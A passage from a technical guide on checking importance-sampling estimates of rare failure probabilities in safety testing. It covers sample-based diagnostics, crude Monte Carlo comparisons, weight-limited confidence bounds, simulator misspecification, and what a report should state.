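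Safety testers face the same danger when they search for a proposal by simulation. In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) analysed the two-sided example for any threshold γ, with the second failure region below −kγ and k less than 3. They proved that the true variance, relative to the squared probability, grows exponentially with γ. But for realistic sample sizes, the estimate settles near the probability of the upper region alone, and with high probability the observed relative variance grows only polynomially, so the estimator looks efficient.

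Arief and colleagues also tested a two-dimensional problem with two failure regions and probabilities as low as 10⁻²⁴. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one region and gave estimates about 50% too low, yet its reported relative error stayed below 5% at all but the most extreme settings. They define relative error as variance divided by squared mean, so 5% on their scale is at most 22% on the scale used here. Even so, the true probability was more than four standard errors from the estimate. Splitting, which doesn't use importance weights, also gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. A cross-entropy search with two components did well. Owen gives a similar example with two independent normal variables, where failure means that the larger one exceeds 6. The cross-entropy method shifts its sampling towards large values of only one variable and gives an estimate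 of about half the true probability.

Missing a region is sometimes harmless. If the second region starts at −8 instead of −4, it contributes only one part in 50 billion to the failure probability. But the variance per sample is still 281. Going by that variance, you would need about 3 × 10¹³ draws, although 450 are enough in practice. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) gives conditions under which it is safe for a proposal to leave out a sufficiently rare way of failing. Using these conditions requires some knowledge of how rare the omitted region is.

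### Checks that use only the samples

Draws from the distribution centred at +4 practically never fall below −4, so the samples, failures and weights are the same whether failure means "above 4" or "beyond 4 on either side". The estimate is accurate for the first definition but half the true value for the second, and no calculation on these samples alone can reveal the error. Such calculations can still reveal other problems, and they take almost no computing time.

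**The share due to the largest weight.** This share is the largest weight among the failing runs divided by the sum of all their weights. If a single run supplies a large part of the estimate, another set of runs could give a very different answer. Owen estimates the probability that a software project with ten tasks of random length, which takes 18 days on average, will take more than 70. When he made every task four times as long on average, one sample out of 10,000 carried 43% of the weight. He fixed this by lengthening only the four tasks that usually determine the finishing date. With 200,000 samples, the estimate was then 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, with a relative error of about 1%.

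In the two-sided example, the largest weight supplies only 0.1% of the estimate, so the check passes. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, recommend a version that uses the weights of all samples, not only the failures. They estimate the largest weight's average share over repeated samples and look for a value below a threshold such as 1%. They prefer this to checking the observed variance because they proved that the observed variance will probably fall below any chosen tolerance by a sample size that depends on the tolerance but not on the difficulty of the problem. The sample size in their proof is extremely large, but they also show the effect in an example with 100 coin tosses.

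Chatterjee and Diaconis also describe a case in which their check fails, which is the simplest form of the two-sided example. The proposal picks one of N points with equal probability. One point has weight (N + 1)/2 and the rest have weight 1/2. Until the sample includes the point with the large weight, all the sampled weights are equal and the check passes, but their average is 1/2 instead of the true value of 1.

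**The effective sample size.** This is the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative as the weighted ones:

nₑ = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

For a failure probability, the sums used to calculate the effective sample size, nₑ, should include only the failing runs. The estimated relative error is then √(1/nₑ − 1/n), where n is the total number of runs, so an nₑ of 100 means a relative error of at most 10%. The check is limited because it detects an imprecise estimate exactly when the error bar does. In the two-sided example, nₑ is about 1,800.

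If the safe runs are included, nₑ for the same 10,000 draws is typically only about ten, because a few harmless draws near zero have huge weights. This low value would lead a user to reject an accurate estimate of the probability that X exceeds 4. Agarwal, Vats and Elvira (2021) point out in *A principled stopping rule for importance sampling* that the number of samples needed depends on the quantity being estimated as well as on the proposal. They stop a simulation when the variability of the estimate itself is small enough.

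Yang and colleagues compute the effective sample size while they train the altered copy of a language model. When the effective sample size falls, they strengthen the penalty that keeps the copy close to the original. This corrects visibly uneven weights, but outputs that the copy never produces don't affect the effective sample size.

Repeating the calculation with ten times as many samples also helps. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) shows that when the weights have infinite variance, the observed variance is always finite but grows greatly with more samples. If the variance per sample keeps rising, that is a reason to change the proposal.

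**The mean of all weights.** If the proposal can generate everything that the nominal distribution can, the mean weight approaches 1 as the number of runs grows. The mean is therefore a good test for programming errors, such as a missing factor of two in a density. It is less useful for checking a failure estimate, because missing a region with a nominal probability of 3 × 10⁻⁵ changes the mean by only 3 × 10⁻⁵.

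The mean weight can also be far from 1 when an estimate is sound. In the first section, one simulator produces a dangerous gust in every crossing. Each run then has a weight of 10⁻⁵, so the mean is 10⁻⁵ instead of 1. The estimated probability of overturning is still sound, but the estimated value of the policy is not.

| Result from 10,000 draws centred at +4 | X above 4 | X beyond 4 on either side |
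|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Reported relative error | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Share due to the largest failing weight | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Effective sample size, failures only | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Mean of all weights | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| True probability | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.33 × 10⁻⁵ |

### Checks that need more runs

Repeating the search from different starting proposals may reveal another way of failing. If a search is equally likely to settle on either of two failure regions, five independent searches all settle on the same one with probability 1/16, and ten do so with probability 1/512. But if one region is hard to find, all the searches may miss it. Repeating only the final sampling step, with the same proposal, cannot reveal a missed region.

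The user has to compare the failures as well as the estimates. In the two-sided example, a proposal centred at −4 also gives 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, so the two estimates agree but are both wrong. Plotting the failures shows that they lie on opposite sides. The remedy is a mixture proposal with a component for each failure region found.

When two estimates with small error bars disagree, the higher one is usually more trustworthy, because missing a region where the event occurs makes an estimate too low. Arief and colleagues reasoned this way when they tested an automated car following a human driver. Crude Monte Carlo found no crashes, so they had no reference value. A single-component cross-entropy search and splitting both gave stable estimates, but a 64-component mixture gave a higher one, which suggested that the first two had missed a region where crashes occur.

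Weighting such estimates in inverse proportion to their estimated variances when averaging them makes the error worse. Owen warns that the estimated variance is typically correlated with the estimate, so runs that miss a region tend to get both a low estimate and a large weight. For a proposal that improves over successive rounds, he suggests weighting round k by √k instead of by its estimated variance. If the true variance falls no faster than 1/k, the variance of the average is then at most an eighth higher than with the best weights.

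**A less rare version of the problem.** The user makes failure common enough for crude Monte Carlo to measure, then compares that measurement with the importance sampling estimate. With the threshold lowered from 4 to 2, the probability of exceeding it on either side is 4.55%, and ten thousand crude samples give this to within about 0.2 percentage points. A proposal centred at +2 will usually give about 2.3%, which shows that it misses the failures on the negative side.

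The check assumes that the easier problem has the same ways of failing, in similar proportions. Suppose that failure occurs if X exceeds the threshold or if a sensor breaks, and that the sensor breaks with probability 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ at any threshold. At a threshold of 2, the broken sensor causes about 0.1% of failures, far too few for 10,000 crude samples to detect. At a threshold of 4, it causes half of them. Using weaker agents to learn where a strong one fails depends on a similar assumption.

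One can also test a method on similarly rare events whose probabilities are known from another calculation, as Yang and colleagues did. Success is evidence that the method works in general, but the proposal distribution for a new event could still miss some of the ways that event can happen.

Crude Monte Carlo sampling does not depend on the proposal, so running it alongside importance sampling can find failures that the proposal misses. But comparing the two estimates is a weak test. In the two-sided example, 100,000 crude samples contain 6.3 failures on average, while the importance-sampling estimate predicts 3.2. A test at the 5% level would detect this difference less than half the time.

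Calculating the importance weight of every crude failure is a much better check. A crude failure at −4.2 has a weight of 6 × 10¹⁰, so the proposal would almost never have produced it. On average, 3.2 of the 100,000 crude samples fall below −4, so the chance of finding at least one is 96%.

If N crude runs contain no failures outside the region that the proposal covers, the 3/N rule from the first section implies that the total probability of such failures is below 3/N with 95% confidence. The user must define the covered region before looking at the crude runs, for example by a limit on the importance weight. After 100,000 runs with no failures outside the region, the bound is 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is useful for a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ but too loose to be much help for one of 10⁻⁹.

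### Confidence bounds from limited weights

The usual error bar assumes that the sample shows roughly how much the weighted outcomes vary. If the weights have a known upper limit, one can prove a confidence bound without this assumption. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) do this in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* for sets of starting conditions from which a controller should keep a system safe. Engineers often calculate such a set from a simplified model. The bound applies to how often the system fails when it starts inside the set and follows a more realistic model.

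Dietrich and colleagues first explore the set with a Gaussian process to find where failures are likely. Their proposal draws from that region with probability α and from the nominal distribution otherwise. This is a defensive mixture, so no weight exceeds W = 1/(1 − α). Let Z̄ be the average weighted outcome over N runs and V its sample variance per run. With probability at least 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

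Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)).

The second term is the ordinary sampling error, calculated from the observed variance. The third accounts for failures with large weights that the sample may have missed. The bound holds for any finite N, provided the runs are independent and drawn from a fixed proposal. The densities must also be computable, the nominal distribution must lie inside the set, and failures must be identified by a reliable test.

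They applied it to a simulated quadrotor that had to stay within a range of heights. With a million runs, α = 0.15 and β = 10⁻⁶, the bound was 0.0138. A standard bound from a million crude runs was 0.0143, and a reference estimate from 100 million crude runs was 0.0137. Importance sampling therefore removed most of the excess over the reference, but the crude bound was only about 4% too high. The formula gives an expected bound of about 0.0139 even for a perfectly placed proposal, so the reported figure seems slightly favourable.

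In a simpler braking task, with a failure probability of 0.00845, the excess shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for crude sampling. This faster rate can't continue indefinitely because the nominal component keeps the variance above zero. The second term eventually dominates, and it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N.

The savings do not carry over to much rarer failures. At 95% confidence, the third term is at least 8.6/N because W can't be below 1, so certifying a failure probability near 10⁻⁶ this way would take around ten million runs or more, however well the proposal works. A crude Monte Carlo test with no failures gives a bound of 3/N. A better formula would not remove the obstacle, because if the proposal misses a region of probability δ and a share λ of the samples comes from the nominal distribution, the samples are likely to reach that region only when λN is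 several times 1/δ.

A tighter limit on the weights of failing runs avoids this problem. If we know that runs fail only when X is above 4, no failing run can have a weight above exp(−8), or 0.00034. With 10,000 draws, the same formula then gives a 95% upper bound of 3.4 × 10⁻⁵, only 7% above the true value. But this limit depends on knowing that no failures lie below −4, which we cannot learn from the samples alone.

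To obtain an upper bound on the failure probability, Arief and colleagues measure each input as a distance from a harmless value and assume that if a combination of inputs causes a failure, increasing any of them also causes one. Under this assumption, a robot that survives a 20-metre-per-second gust on a 10-degree slope will also survive weaker gusts on gentler slopes. Each safe test therefore rules out failure for every milder combination. A neural network learns a smooth boundary, and the method adjusts it until the region labelled safe contains only combinations that the tests have ruled out. All failures then lie in the remaining region, so the probability of that region is at least the probability of failure.

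The method finds the dominating points of this region and samples from a mixture centred on them. In the car-following test, the mixture needed 42 components, compared with 5,644 when the safe tests were used without a neural network. Arief and colleagues estimate that checking whether the crash rate is below 10⁻⁸ would take 1,000 runs, or about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for crude Monte Carlo. The theory assumes normally distributed inputs, and the guarantee no longer holds if the shape assumption is wrong. For instance, a moderate gust might rock the robot at its natural frequency when a stronger one would not. In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) develop the approach further and again warn that underestimation can go undetected.

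### Errors that sampling cannot remove

All of these checks compare the estimate with the failure probability in the simulator under the chosen nominal distribution. More simulation cannot correct a mistake in the simulator or in that distribution.

The simplest mistake is using the wrong event rate ε. If dangerous gusts strike the robot once in 10,000 crossings instead of once in 100,000, the true failure probability is 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁶, and the expected loss per crossing is 20 units instead of 2. The error bar from the simulation is just as narrow despite the mistake. If failure requires two independent gusts, a tenfold error in ε makes the estimate wrong by a factor of about 100.

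The gust rate usually comes from limited data. An estimate based on ten gusts in a million crossings has a relative error of about 32%. If the simulation has a relative error of 10%, the total is about 33%, and a perfect simulation would only reduce it to 32%. Collecting more wind data would therefore help much more than running more simulations.

The accuracy of an estimate also depends on the shape of the nominal distribution. Aditri (2026), in *Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification*, fitted a normal distribution to the daily returns of a stock-market fund, then generated the "true" returns from Student-t distributions with the same mean and variance but heavier tails. Aditri used importance sampling to estimate value at risk, the loss that a portfolio exceeds on only, say, 1% of days. The estimates were precise but systematically too low, and the error grew as the tails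 became heavier and the losses more extreme.

This effect can be large. A loss of more than four standard deviations has a probability of 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ under the normal distribution and 1.8 × 10⁻³, about 56 times higher, under the heaviest-tailed distribution in the study. The normal model understates the value at risk by about 11% at the 1% level and about 32% at the 0.1% level.

Aditri compares importance sampling with a method that considers every distribution on a grid of losses with given moments, such as the mean and variance. The method reports the range of value at risk across those distributions. Its intervals are wider but were more reliable when the assumed tails were wrong. However, they depend on the moments, which the study computed from the normal model. The heaviest-tailed distribution has a fourth moment three times that of the normal, so requiring the normal's fourth moment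 excludes that distribution even when it is the true one. Aditri acknowledges that the moments may be wrong.

A simulator can also be unable to produce a failure that occurs in reality. If it treats the ground as rigid, the simulated robot will never sink into mud under any proposal distribution, and all weights and error bars will look normal. Real trials can reveal such gaps, but they need as many runs as any other crude Monte Carlo test. Comparing how often more common events occur in simulation and in real trials, such as the robot slipping or leaning, takes fewer trials and can expose errors in the simulated physics. This comparison may not reveal a failure that has no milder form.

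Conditions may also change after the estimate is made. If only the nominal distribution changes, the user can often reuse the old runs by recalculating their weights. For example, if gusts become twice as common in winter, the estimate doubles without new simulations. This works as long as the old proposal covered the conditions that have become common. If ice makes the robot easier to overturn, or an update changes its controller, the recorded outcomes are out of date and the user has to run the simulations again.

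Failures in use can further test the estimate. If the true probability of a fall were 10⁻⁶ per crossing, the chance of two or more falls in the first 100,000 crossings would be only about 0.5%. That many falls would therefore be strong evidence that the estimate was too low or no longer applied.

### What to report

A report of a rare-event estimate should state:

- the exact definition of failure, the unit of exposure (such as one crossing or one hour), and the versions of the agent and simulator;
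- the nominal distribution, the data behind each important rate, and the uncertainty of those rates;
- the proposal distribution, how the user found it, the share of nominal samples, and whether it was fixed before the final runs;
- the number of runs, including those used in the search, and the number of failures of each kind;
- the estimate with its relative error, the share due to the largest failing weight, and the effective sample size for failures only;
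- the results from every starting proposal, including those the user rejected, and where their failures occurred;
- the comparison with crude Monte Carlo on a less rare version of the problem;
- the number of crude runs on the real problem, the importance weight of every failure among them, and the resulting bound on what the proposal may have missed;
- for a guaranteed bound, the confidence level, the limit on the weights, and the assumptions that justify it;
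- how the estimate changes under other plausible event rates and tail shapes;
- the failures that the simulator cannot produce, and the changes in conditions or software that would require a new estimate.
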